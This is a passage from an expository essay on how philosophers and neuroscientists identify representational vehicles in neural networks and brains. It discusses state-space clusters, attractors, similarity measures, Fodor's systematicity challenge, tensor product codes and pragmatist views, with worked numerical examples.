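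Shea also proposed testing whether a cluster is a vehicle by intervening on the network. If it is, adjusting the weights to cancel its contribution should reduce performance on the samples in that cluster to chance, while leaving performance on other samples mostly intact. This result would be better evidence than the clustering itself, which might have no effect on behaviour.

### What counts as close

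Distances in state space depend partly on each unit's scale. Suppose we multiply everything that feeds into unit 2 of the plant network by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten. If the hidden units replace negative totals with 0, unit 2's activations become ten times as large but have the same effect on the output, so the network gives the same answers. But the clusters change. A, B and D are now within about 4 of one another, as are C, E and F, and the two groups are at least 9 apart. Each group mixes milky and clear sap.

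In his thesis, Shea proposed measuring the distance between two points by the difference they make to the next layer. His reason was that the same distance may matter more in some regions of state space than in others, but the proposal also remedies the problem with changes of scale. The change of scale doesn't affect the output totals in the table, so A, B and C stay together on this measure.

This seems the right way to defend clusters, but it moves the view closer to the one that identifies vehicles by causal role, since points now count as close when they have similar effects. It also makes clusters relative to whatever uses them. Suppose a second output unit receives input only from unit 2 and uses it to distinguish short plants from tall ones. For that output, A, B and D form one cluster, and C, E and F form another. The two groupings do not conflict, because they carry different contents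 along different directions in state space. Researchers look for this arrangement in real networks when they run experiments on linear encoding. But we can't list the layer's vehicles without saying which later process uses each one.

### Facts outside the system

In his thesis, Shea used samples from the outside world to find which regions of state space matter. He later defended a more general claim in *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013), that facts outside a system partly determine which of its states are its vehicles.

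His example is a device that takes two sets of blobs as input. It cuts each blob into as many pieces as there are blobs in the other set, then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each set. Suppose the first set has two blobs with a total area of 18, and the second has three blobs with a total area of 10. Each set becomes six pieces, and the output is six blobs with a total area of 28. The device has both multiplied 2 by 3 and added 18 to 10.

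Shea argues that what the device computes depends on how it fits into its surroundings. If a teacher uses it to show children how to multiply, the vehicles are numbers of separate blobs, and small differences in area don't matter. If a printer uses it to work out how much ink two patterns will need, each difference in area makes a different vehicle, and the boundaries between blobs don't matter. The internal causes and effects are the same in both cases, so internal causal role could not determine which set of vehicles the device has. On the causal abstraction account, the device implements both algorithms.

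Philosophers had usually assumed that one could identify the vehicles by looking only inside the system, and Shea keeps part of this assumption. He requires each type of vehicle to correspond to a real internal property, and the system's surroundings determine only which of these properties count as vehicles. This preserves the advantages of positing real vehicles, such as being able to explain why an error at one step affects only the steps that depend on it, and why a person can gain or lose a single belief.

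Shea's proposal gives a principled way to choose between some rival groupings, rather than leaving the choice to the investigator, as long as there is an independent fact about what the system's task is. People decide what the blob device is for, but evolution or learning could determine an animal's task. The proposal doesn't help when two groupings explain the same performance of the same task in the same surroundings. Lewis's definition leaves a mental term without a unique referent in this kind of case.

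### Attractors

In the plant network, activity passes through each layer once. If a network has feedback connections, its activations keep changing after an input arrives, and they may settle into a stable state. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves from a range of starting points. Take a single unit whose activation x changes at the rate

x − x³

If x is between 0 and 1, it rises towards 1, and if it is above 1, it falls towards 1. Any negative starting value leads to −1 in the same way. The unit therefore has attractors at 1 and −1, and its starting value determines which one it approaches.

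Robert Rupert proposed in 1998 that we use dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time, to individuate mental representations. Like Schneider, he wanted to do this without relying on their meanings. Attractors are natural candidates because a network's equations determine them regardless of what they mean. Rupert emphasised that representations, described this way, emerge from a person's causal interactions with the environment. He argued that this makes it more plausible that at least our most basic representations refer to things because of their causal history.

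Attractors have an important advantage over clusters because they do not depend on how we measure distance. If we rescale the axes of state space, or stretch the space smoothly in some other reversible way, we move the attractors but don't create or destroy any. The system also still approaches corresponding attractors from corresponding starting points.

But some systems never settle, and a brain that constantly receives new input may be one of them. If we add an input I to the example, the activation changes at the rate

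x − x³ + I

When the input I rises above about 0.385, the attractor on the negative side disappears, and a unit that was approaching it starts to move towards the positive one. If the input keeps varying, the unit may always be moving towards a state it never reaches. If only the states a system settles into counted as vehicles, this unit would have none, even if its activation reliably guided behaviour.

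One response is that attractors can be repeating cycles as well as single points. Shea extended his view to networks with feedback by taking the vehicles to be attractors or other component processes that explain how activity unfolds. On this view, a process that takes time can be a vehicle, though the passing states within it need not be vehicles themselves. This works well for a system that repeats a rhythm, but if the early and late parts of a cycle guide different actions, the cycle seems to contain at least two vehicles.

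We could instead group a system's present states by where each would lead if the input stayed the same. A system that never settles still has such tendencies at every moment. However, this identifies a state by what it would cause in other circumstances, so it again relies on causal role. This grouping also leaves open whether a vehicle survives when a change in the input or the weights moves the boundary between two basins.

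### Comparing two state spaces

Vehicles are more useful to psychology if we can re-identify them in another system. Paul Churchland held that concepts with similar meanings lie close together in a network's state space. Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that his view gave no way to compare one person with another. Two state spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions, and those dimensions must match in meaning. To check that they match, we would already need an account of when two things have the same meaning.

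Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied with a test that does not require matching dimensions, so the networks can have different numbers of units. One presents the same m stimuli to two networks and records the point each stimulus produces in their hidden layers. Measuring the distance between every pair of points within each network gives two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances, and one then calculates the correlation between the lists. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of points have the same shape, whatever its size and orientation.

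They applied the test to networks that had learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in several ways. Three of the encodings presented measurements of reflected light in different formats. The fourth gave only each sample's position in a list, which was in order of colour. One experiment used networks with three hidden units, and another varied the number from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

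| Comparison of hidden layers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Different encodings of the light measurements | above 0.8 |
| Same encoding, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.934 on average |
| Light measurements against list positions, 3 to 10 hidden units | about 0.3 |

The agreement between different light encodings is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of them had almost perfectly correlated distances before any training, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of those. Only the encoding by list position differed much from the others, and the second experiment found little agreement there. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained these networks for less time. The later version of their study, from 2000, supports this explanation. Shea reports that it compared the rank order of the distances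 and found high scores between all networks with at least three hidden units.

The result for different numbers of hidden units is more impressive. In networks that received the light measurements, distances in the hidden layer had an average correlation of only 0.232 with distances in the input. The networks had therefore rearranged the samples considerably, and in much the same way. However, we would expect some agreement because all the networks had learned to separate the same five colours.

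In 1998 Churchland adopted the idea behind the test and proposed that a point's content depends on its position relative to other meaningful points and on its causal relations to the environment. Fodor and Lepore answered that layers with different numbers of units could not share contents, because each extra unit would add a dimension of meaning. Their objection assumes that single units carry the meanings, which Shea denies. On his view, the arrangement of points identifies the vehicles, and what the samples have in common determines the vehicles' contents. If two networks form clusters and have learned the same task from the same samples, he takes a high score on the test to be sufficient for the same contents. A high score isn't necessary, because two networks could have the same clusters in different arrangements.

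Fodor and Lepore also argued that similarity of content makes no sense unless identity of content is possible. Shea agreed, but pointed out that a perfect similarity score would be a case of identity, even if it never occurred in practice.

A low score is poor evidence that two networks have different vehicles. The plant network gives the same answers before and after we rescale unit 2, but the test finds a correlation of only about 0.24 between the two versions. Units with a fixed maximum activation can't be rescaled in exactly this way, so the problem is worse for some networks than for others.

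Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they compare a brain with a model, because they don't know which units of the model correspond to which measurements of the brain. In *Representational Similarity Analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed a method that also compares patterns of distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues showed that this method can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism, which might explain why findings conflict about whether artificial networks resemble primate vision. In *The topology of representational geometry*, Brown and Farivar argue that comparing pairs of distances doesn't capture the shape of a representational space at all. There are now many competing measures, and according to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, researchers still don't agree on what makes two neural systems alike.

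### Structural resemblance and Newman's objection

Churchland's proposal leads naturally to the view that relations among vehicles match relations among the things they represent. Distances between marks on a map correspond to distances between towns, whereas the symbols in a digital computer have an arbitrary relation to what they stand for. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, argued that processing and vehicles may be so closely connected in networks that connectionists are committed to a resemblance theory of content. He and Jon Opie developed this view for networks. For example, a colour network might represent orange as between red and yellow because its point for orange lies between its points for red and yellow.

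In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a problem for Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world, and the same problem affects structural resemblance. Suppose four towns lie along a road. We can pair any four states of a network with the towns, one to each, and define a relation N that holds between two states exactly when their towns are neighbours. Under N, the states have the same structure as the towns, although the only fact about the states we used was their number.

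In general, let R be a relation on a set A, and let f pair each member of A with a different member of a set B. Define a relation S on B as follows:

S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when R(a, b) holds

B then contains a copy of A's structure. A suitable f exists whenever B has at least as many members as A, so if any relation is allowed, every large enough set of states resembles the towns. Shea also thinks such a match between structures is far too easy to achieve to explain content by itself.

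Defenders reply that a resemblance counts only if the system uses it. Shea uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's term "exploitable relations" for connections to the world that help a system perform its task. In the example, N is not exploitable unless something in the network responds to it. In 2017 Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski stated a similar requirement in terms of interventions. If a rat uses an internal map to find its way home, making the map less like the maze should make the rat less successful.

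This seems to answer Newman adequately, because relations that exist only by definition make no difference to what a system does. It also makes structural resemblance an empirical matter. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's test to a wider range of networks. Networks that sorted colours developed consistent arrangements, which matched the relations in human colour judgements. Face-recognition networks could arrange the categories differently from one another, and some arrangements did not reflect any intuitive similarity between faces, which suggests that the task does not require any particular arrangement. The colour networks fit the view better, but a match with human judgements does not show that later units use the distances between colours.

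Causal role is again central, because the system must use the resemblance. Researchers have to find out which relations among the system's states affect later processing before they can say whether the relevant relations match the world. Resemblance is a further condition that could rule out some groupings of states that fit the causal account equally well. But researchers can apply it only after deciding which states stand in those relations. In a colour network, these could be exact activation patterns or whole clusters, and the same distances might mirror the relations among colours in either case.

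## The view that a representation must be a separate, locatable part

On the state-space view, the same units can carry several contents at once, as one layer of the plant network did with sap and height. Some philosophers want vehicles to be more definite, because they think that if a representation causes behaviour, it should be a particular thing, present at some place and time, that can have effects while other representations have none.

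### Beliefs that act one at a time

Everyday explanations of behaviour seem to assume something similar. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes Alice, who wants to send some email and to talk to her research assistant, and believes she can do both at her office. If she goes, then according to common sense she may have gone only because she wanted to talk to the assistant, even though the email would have been reason enough on another day.

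In another of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did, or whether both did.

Ramsey and colleagues call this assumption *propositional modularity*. It holds that beliefs and similar states have contents, help cause other mental states and behaviour, and are functionally discrete. Because beliefs are discrete, one can be active while another is idle, and a person can gain or lose a single belief, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

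Most older models of memory fit this assumption. In a semantic network, for instance, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One can delete one node without changing the others, and a search may end without activating a particular node, such as the one for "cats have paws".

Jerry Fodor held that a thought can affect behaviour only if the system contains a separate symbol for its content, and that the symbol has its effects because of its form. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, quotes this as "No intentional causation without explicit representation". Fodor did not apply this principle to every rule the system follows. Some rules have to be built into the machinery, since a system that had to consult a rule before following any rule could never start.

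### A network that stores sixteen propositions

To show how a memory could lack separate beliefs, Ramsey and colleagues trained a network called Network A to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. It had four hidden units, one output unit and sixteen input units, eight for the subject of the proposition and eight for the rest. "Dogs have fur" was encoded as 11000011 00001111. After training, the output was above 0.9 for each true proposition, such as "fish have gills", and below 0.1 for each false one, such as "cats have fins". The network also correctly classified "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

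No part of Network A stores "dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a role in a given response. They then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Network B differed from Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition.

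They concluded that if human memory works like this, then nothing in the brain is a belief, just as nothing in a fire is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. They did not argue that human memory does work like this, and they conceded that a hidden, functionally discrete code would seriously undermine their argument. For example, a word processor may scatter parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and no other.

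Network A can in fact lose a single proposition, at least in principle. It has 68 weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. It also has five *biases*, which are constants added to the totals of the hidden and output units, so training sets 73 numbers in all. Let g₁ list how sensitive the output for "dogs have fur" is to each of these numbers, and let g₂ to g₁₆ do the same for the other propositions. A small change δ in the 73 numbers lowers the first output by ε and leaves the rest almost unchanged if

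g₁·δ = −ε, and gᵢ·δ = 0 for i = 2, …, 16

This gives sixteen equations in 73 unknowns. They have a solution unless g₁ is a weighted sum of the other lists, and repeating such small steps could eventually make the network forget that dogs have fur. So Henry could forget where his keys are even if the belief had no separate location. But if the equations are independent, they leave 57 degrees of freedom, so many different changes to the weights would erase the same proposition, and there is no reason to single out one of them as the removal of the vehicle.

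Clouseau's case is harder because it concerns which beliefs are active in one episode. Critics suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that a belief might be the pattern of activation that a proposition produces in the hidden units. They answered that patterns are too brief, since most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time. The critics then proposed that a lasting belief is a disposition to produce such a pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that all of a network's dispositions depend on the same weights, so one disposition cannot be active while another is idle.

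This reply works for Network A, which produces each answer in a single pass and never reasons from one stored proposition to another. It works less well for a network that reasons in steps, which might go through the pattern for "the hotel is closed" on one occasion and the pattern for "the train is out of service" on another. The two beliefs would then act separately even though the same weights stored both. Some philosophers also doubt that common sense makes any assumptions about how the brain stores beliefs. If they are right, Network A could not refute common sense.

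Ramsey and colleagues also argued that networks which store "dogs have fur" share nothing that would make them a single psychological kind. This was too pessimistic, at least about activations, because Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks started from different weights but still developed similar arrangements of activations for their colour samples.

### Parts that must be present in the whole

Another version of the demand for separate parts concerns complex thoughts. Anyone who can think that the cat is chasing the dog can also think that the dog is chasing the cat. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) challenged connectionists to explain this *systematicity*. The classical view's simple explanation is that both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, and that mental processes respond to symbols and their positions. A mind that can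 form one thought therefore has what it needs to form the other.

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, turned this explanation into a strict condition. One representation is a *classical constituent* of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. The word "cat" meets this condition in the written sentence "the cat is chasing the dog", because nobody can write the sentence without writing "cat".

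They were arguing against Paul Smolensky, who had proposed a way for networks to represent structure without constituents of this kind. In his *tensor product representations*, each symbol and each role a symbol can play has its own vector, or list of numbers. To put a symbol in a role, one multiplies every number in the symbol's vector by every number in the role's vector. One then adds together the results for all the symbol-role pairs.

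Let *cat* be (3, 1) and *dog* (1, 2), and let the role of chaser be (1, 1) and the role of chased (1, −1). Four units are enough to represent that the cat is chasing the dog:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat as chaser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog as chased | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Activation (the sum) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

If the dog is chasing the cat instead, the activations are (4, −2, 3, 1), so the network distinguishes the two thoughts. Writing u₁ to u₄ for the activations, we can recover each symbol from the sum:

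- chaser = ((u₁ + u₂)/2, (u₃ + u₄)/2) = (3, 1), which is *cat*
- chased = ((u₁ − u₂)/2, (u₃ − u₄)/2) = (1, 2), which is *dog*

Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this kind of recovery is exact for any number of pairs, as long as no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Both symbols contribute to all four units, so neither has a place of its own. The pattern for the cat as chaser, (3, 3, 1, 1), does not occur when the activations are (4, 2, 3, −1), so it is not a classical constituent. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that such a component cannot explain anything, because a pattern that does not occur cannot have effects.

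They also argued that an explanation of systematicity has to show why it must occur, given the laws that govern minds. In their view, it is not enough that a network can think systematically, because one could just as easily wire up a network that can't. Hadley points out that if this argument works against Smolensky's system, it probably works against the other connectionist systems of the time.

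### Replies to Fodor

Tim van Gelder replied in 1990 that there are two ways to build a complex representation from parts. In *concatenative* composition, the parts occur inside the whole, as words do in a sentence. *Functional* composition requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering the parts from it. Smolensky's vectors are functionally compositional, and van Gelder saw no reason why systematic thought should need more than that.

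In an experiment the same year, David Chalmers trained one network to compress sentences into single patterns of activation. He trained another to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive form, without first extracting the words. The second network also succeeded with sentences it had not been trained on. The structure of a sentence therefore affected the processing even though its words were not separately present in the pattern.

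Chalmers also argued that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning proves too much. They accepted that a network could implement a classical system, so they could not consistently hold that networks cannot have structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, argued that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations, so the disagreement could not mainly be about whether to have them.

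*Connectionist Languages of Thought* concedes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but maintains that the supposed counterexamples, including van Gelder's and Chalmers's, do not refute their conclusion. Some years later, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view had admitted in print that connectionists had explained systematicity in a non-classical way.

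For vehicles, the condition on constituents seems too strong. Suppose we replace the cat with another dog by adding (−2, −2, 1, 1) to the four activations, which become (2, 0, 4, 0). Every unit changes, but only the recovered chaser is different: it is now *dog*, and the recovered chased is still *dog*. A later unit that responds only to the chaser will react, and one that responds only to the chased will not. We can therefore change one constituent and observe its effects separately.

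Whether *cat* has its own place also depends on the choice of role vectors. If the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations would be (3, 1, 1, 2), with *cat* in units 1 and 3 and *dog* in units 2 and 4. With suitable changes to the outgoing weights, the next layer would receive exactly the same inputs in both versions. It would be strange if *cat* had a vehicle in one version and none in the other when all later processing is the same.

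However, van Gelder's condition is too weak to identify vehicles. If we numbered every English sentence, there would be a reliable procedure for getting from each number back to the words, but a system that stored the numbers might never use it. We could also split the four activations differently, treating units 1 and 3 as the chaser, (4, 3), and units 2 and 4 as the chased, (2, −1). These are the wrong parts only because nothing in the network uses its activations in that way. Later processing determines which parts are real, so this defence of superposed constituents relies on causal role.

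Trained networks seem to use codes of this general kind. Zhang and McCoy trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols, then approximated each internal state as a linear transformation of a sum of symbol-and-position products. When they replaced the real states with these approximations, the networks produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. Approximations of this form captured about 94% of the variation in the small networks' states, and more than 60% in each of three large language models that processed simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef".

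The linear transformation can treat each position differently, so the good fit mainly shows that the symbols' contributions are added together. But the fit makes Smolensky's scheme more than a theoretical possibility, and it is consistent with other evidence of linear encoding in trained networks.

### Information that is ready to use

A system that can recover a constituent may still have to do a lot of work to get it. *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, gives the example of "∛125" and "5". Both expressions refer to the same number, but only "5" does so explicitly, and computation is the process of getting from the first to the second.

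People tend to think of explicit information as being like words on a page. Steiner lists four properties of words that Kirsh examined. Words have a definite location, keep their meaning when they move to a new context, have a determinate meaning, and are available to a reader without translation. Kirsh thought we should not simply assume that mental representations have these properties, and replaced them with four conditions:

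- The vehicles are easily separable from one another.
- It is trivial to identify a symbol's form and meaning.
- The process that uses a symbol can read it in constant time, meaning a time that does not grow with the size of the problem, and the symbol fits within that process's span of attention.
- The information that a symbol makes explicit depends on the set of processes it activates in constant time.

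Superposed constituents might meet all four of Kirsh's conditions. In the network with four units, a single layer of weights recovers either symbol in one step, so the symbols are easy to separate even though they share every unit. The conditions therefore restrict location less than the comparison with words suggests. Kirsh wrote that explicitness has more to do with how quickly a system can use information than with its structure.

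These conditions are too strong to require of every vehicle, though Kirsh did not propose them for that purpose. A system might take a long time to interpret a pattern before acting on it, as a reader might work out ∛125 before dialling 5, but the pattern would have carried the content all along.

Steiner objects to views that define explicitness by access. A specialised part of the visual system may contain information that affects what a person does even though few other processes can use it. Such views also fail to distinguish information a system could use now from information it is using. That distinction matters for Clouseau, who could have used either belief but may have used only one. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) proposes a compromise that treats explicitness as a matter of degree but keeps a structural requirement.

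### A place of its own for each content

Many neuroscientists and philosophers expect an explanation of a mental capacity to assign each step to a different part of the brain. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston divides this expectation into two claims. The first, *injective mapping*, is that each content in an algorithm has its own vehicle, spatially and functionally distinct from the vehicles of the other contents. The second, *causal isomorphism*, is that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a particular causal relation between those vehicles.

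His main evidence against both claims is an experiment that Valerio Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots and then looked left or right to report an answer. On each trial, a cue told them to judge either the direction most of the dots were moving or the most common colour. The researchers recorded from cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in flexible behaviour. The great majority of the cells responded to some mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the eventual choice, so no group of cells was devoted to any one of them.

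The four variables were easier to distinguish when the researchers analysed the whole population. They summarised its activity with twelve dimensions and found a direction for each variable in this reduced state space. Both motion and colour affected the activity on every trial, but only the one relevant to the task consistently moved it towards one of the two choices.

Mante and colleagues then trained an artificial network on the same tasks to see how this could happen. In each task, the network's activity moved along a line of stable states towards a choice. A brief pulse of irrelevant information pushed the activity off the line, but it returned to the same point. After a pulse of relevant information, it returned to a different point, closer to one of the choices.

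Shea has suggested that the brain area has one vehicle for the cue and another that varies along two dimensions, motion and colour. Burnston asks why we shouldn't count separate vehicles for motion and colour, or a single vehicle that varies along three dimensions. He finds no reason to prefer one way of dividing the cells, or of dividing the process into stages, because activity at every moment has a position along all four directions.

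This argument gets its strength from the mixed responses of individual cells. The population analysis adds little, since it would describe even a system with neatly separated parts in terms of patterns across all of them. The argument also counts more strongly against the requirement that representations occupy separate places than against Shea. In the passages Burnston quotes, Shea requires different contents at different stages and causal relations between vehicles, but he doesn't require different places, and his clusters already shared the units of a layer.

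### Why location is not enough

A separate part may also fail to be a vehicle. Suppose the plant network had an extra unit that was active exactly when a plant had milky sap, but that had no outgoing connections. The unit would have a definite location and carry perfect information about the sap, but nothing in the network would use it.

Burnston describes a possible example of unused information in the brain. On one model of how monkeys choose between rewards, some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, represent the available options and their values. Other cells use these signals to compute the value of the chosen option. In 2015 Laurence Hunt and colleagues tested this model in monkeys weighing rewards against drawbacks such as delay. The activity of some cells correlated with the chosen value. But activity across the area also built up faster when that value was high,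 and once the researchers took this into account, the chosen value explained nothing further about the cells' responses. The correlation seemed to be a by-product of how quickly the population of cells reached a decision.

This suggests that nothing uses the signal, but doesn't prove it. A later area could still respond to these cells, whatever made them correlate with value, and only an intervention could rule that out. The same study found that the values of particular options did explain cells' responses, even after the researchers accounted for the overall pattern of activity.

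One place can also carry different contents at different times. Erin Rich and Joni Wallis taught monkeys which reward went with each of four pictures, then let them choose between two pictures at a time. Using a decoder trained on activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, they found that the activity switched repeatedly between patterns for the values of the two pictures. When the values were close, the activity switched more often and the monkeys took longer to choose. If these patterns guide the choice, they act one at a time, as Clouseau's beliefs do, but they occur in the same cells.

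### Separate in function only

Burnston and Steiner both accept that vehicles can overlap. Steiner's definition of explicit content requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying that content, but the structure doesn't need stable spatial boundaries. Every neuron in it may also belong to other active structures, and researchers can tell the structures apart by when they are active and how they are connected. Steiner rules out only total overlap, in which two contents have exactly the same active parts.

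That restriction would exclude *cat* and *dog* in the network with four units, although each has its own effects. Steiner accepts that contents stored on top of one another can be causes, so the definition separates explicit from inexplicit storage and doesn't tell us which states are vehicles. Under this definition, we also identify the vehicle, a set of firing neurons, partly by the meaning we attribute to it, which is little help when both the vehicle and its content are in doubt.

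Burnston allows the vehicles of different contents to overlap completely. On his proposal, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on how the system's activity changes, and if those effects lead the system to perform its task. The network that Mante and colleagues trained meets this condition. On a given trial, motion drives its choice while colour, which is represented in the same units, does not. Ramsey and colleagues thought a distributed network could not do this. The network shows that representations can act separately without occupying separate places, but motion and colour are current inputs rather than stored beliefs, so it isn't a complete reply to the case of Clouseau.

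Functional separability is therefore a version of the view that causal role identifies vehicles. The representations of motion and colour are separate because they have different effects, and the task determines which effects matter. This keeps the appeal of separate parts, because we can still say that one representation had an effect and another did not.

Burnston's condition is more useful for counting vehicles than for locating them. If motion and colour have different effects, there are two vehicles, but many directions in state space might correlate with motion. Mante and colleagues chose their directions by fitting each cell's responses to the four variables and then adjusting the results to be at right angles to each other. The standard procedure keeps the first direction fixed and adjusts the later ones, so the result can depend on the order of the variables. Experimenters could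 test the candidate directions by pushing activity along each one, which is again a test of causal role.

Dropping the requirement that a representation be a separate, locatable part also greatly increases the number of candidates, unless some other restriction replaces it. If vehicles have to be separate sets of units, there are at most 81 ways to divide four units between two contents, since each unit can belong to one content, the other or neither. If a vehicle can be any direction in the state space of those four units, there are infinitely many candidates. Constructive abstraction also requires separate parts, but this requirement rules out much less once researchers may re-describe the activations first. One could keep some restriction on physical states for other reasons, as Derek Shiller does for the states that realise consciousness.

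## The view that investigators draw the boundaries

If vehicles need not be separate parts, a network contains far more candidates than anyone could test, so researchers study the ones that suit their questions and instruments. Pragmatists about representation hold that researchers' purposes partly determine what represents what. Pragmatists disagree about whether those purposes help determine only what the vehicles represent or also which states count as vehicles.

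### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan combines realism about vehicles with pragmatism about content, and she uses a device that adds as an illustration. Describing the device takes two mappings. A *realisation function* groups its physical states into types by their causal role, and an *interpretation function* assigns a number to each type. Suppose the device treats all voltages between 1.6 and 2.4 alike, and all voltages between 2.6 and 3.4 alike, and if it then receives one input of each type, it always produces an output between 4.6 and 5.4. These three ranges are the vehicles, and interpreting them as 2, 3 and 5 gives them their contents.

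For Egan, a theory of a cognitive ability specifies the mathematical function the system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and how those structures correlate with the system's normal surroundings. This is enough to explain why the system succeeds. A statement such as "this state represents a fly" is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability people wanted to explain. A researcher who studies a frog's place in its environment can appropriately say that its state represents a fly, while one who studies how its visual mechanisms work can appropriately say that the state represents a small dark moving thing. Egan adds in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.

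Egan counts as a realist because the structures have their causal roles whatever anyone thinks about them. But on her account a structure functions as a representation only when someone has assigned it a content. Her view therefore gives a definite answer, independent of investigators, about how the system's states group together, but whether those groups are vehicles depends on investigators. This makes her realism more modest than the name suggests.

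Mace and Roskies think that finding vehicles depends on guesses about content. Egan also argues, in reply, that researchers need only an experimental variable, such as a feature of a stimulus, that correlates with neural activity. The correlation is an objective fact that helps to determine content, but it isn't the content. This distinction seems fair. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, suggests that computation and content may be more closely linked than Egan allows, which could be a more serious problem. If a system's contents help to determine which function it computes, then pragmatism about content would also apply to the computation, and therefore to the vehicles.

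### Representation as a way of modelling

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks philosophers have spent too much effort on defining representation. He asks instead what scientists gain by talking about it. Suppose someone finds an unfamiliar computer on a beach. They would probably describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates, because they could then use the rules of logic to model how one pulse causes another.

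Richmond argues that neuroscientists do the same with the brain, using the environment as their model. A mouse that has wandered in search of food can often take an efficient path home. That path is geometrically related to the distances and directions the mouse has travelled. Researchers who say that the mouse's brain represents distances and directions are proposing that causes and effects inside the brain follow this relation. On this view, an error occurs when the brain departs from the model, and researchers may ignore the error or study it, depending on what they want to explain.

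This would be a bad definition of representation, because one person's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, is an excellent model of another person's, but neither represents the other. Richmond accepts this because he isn't offering a definition. He also considers himself a realist, because he thinks the neurons, activities and processes that scientists describe are real and that scientists' claims about causes can be true. For example, an ecologist can truly say that fish numbers fell because there were fewer trees, even if biologists can't define "fish" or "tree".

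Evidence also limits which representations researchers can posit. Activity in the hippocampus correlates with a rodent's location and with the direction it intends to turn. Richmond reports evidence that the second correlation arises only because animals move to one side as they prepare to turn, which favours the model based on location. But if two models fitted all such evidence equally well, he would have no reason to ask which one described the real representations.

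Egan and Richmond are therefore both realists about the causal structure of the brain. According to Mace and Roskies, Rosa Cao and Mazviita Chirimuuta go further and are pragmatists about vehicles as well as contents. Richmond reads Cao as holding that whether something is a representation depends partly on the explanatory context and on how scientists use it.

### Finding the same vehicle again

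Caitlin Mace's main argument concerns the evidence for vehicle realism. It has four steps:

1. The best reason to believe that a pattern of neural activity is real, and not a product of one instrument or one experimenter's bias, is that researchers can find it again at other times, in other brains and with other tools.
2. No two patterns are exactly alike, so finding "the same" pattern requires a standard of similarity.
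3. Neuroscientists obtain a standard by *coarse-graining*, which means ignoring some of the differences.
4. The differences they ignore may be ones that the brain uses.

So researchers may succeed in finding a pattern again without having found a vehicle.

A realist might resist the first step and look for better evidence than re-identification. Mace considers several ways to get it. One is to build an instrument that detects only real vehicles, but to check the instrument we would already need to know which patterns are real vehicles. Another is to find a law connecting vehicles with something easier to measure, but testing the law would require the same knowledge. A third is to manipulate a vehicle and observe its effects, but Mace replies that present methods change too much at once to show which property had the effect.

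For the second step, requiring the same number of neurons with the same connections would be far too strict, because connections differ between brains and change within one brain from moment to moment. Researchers therefore smooth and average their recordings, and Mace points out that they must do this even to find the same pattern twice in one animal with one instrument. She adapts Shea's requirements for sorting a network's states into types, and notes that one of them, to ignore the details of particular patterns, might lead researchers to ignore the vehicles themselves.

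In an invented example, a neuron fires at 10, 12, 60 and 62 milliseconds during one tenth of a second, and at 10, 35, 60 and 85 milliseconds during another. Both sequences contain four spikes, so a researcher who measures firing rates will treat them as the same. A receiving cell that adds up spikes over the whole period will also respond to both in the same way. But a cell that fires only when two spikes arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other will respond to the first sequence and not to the second.

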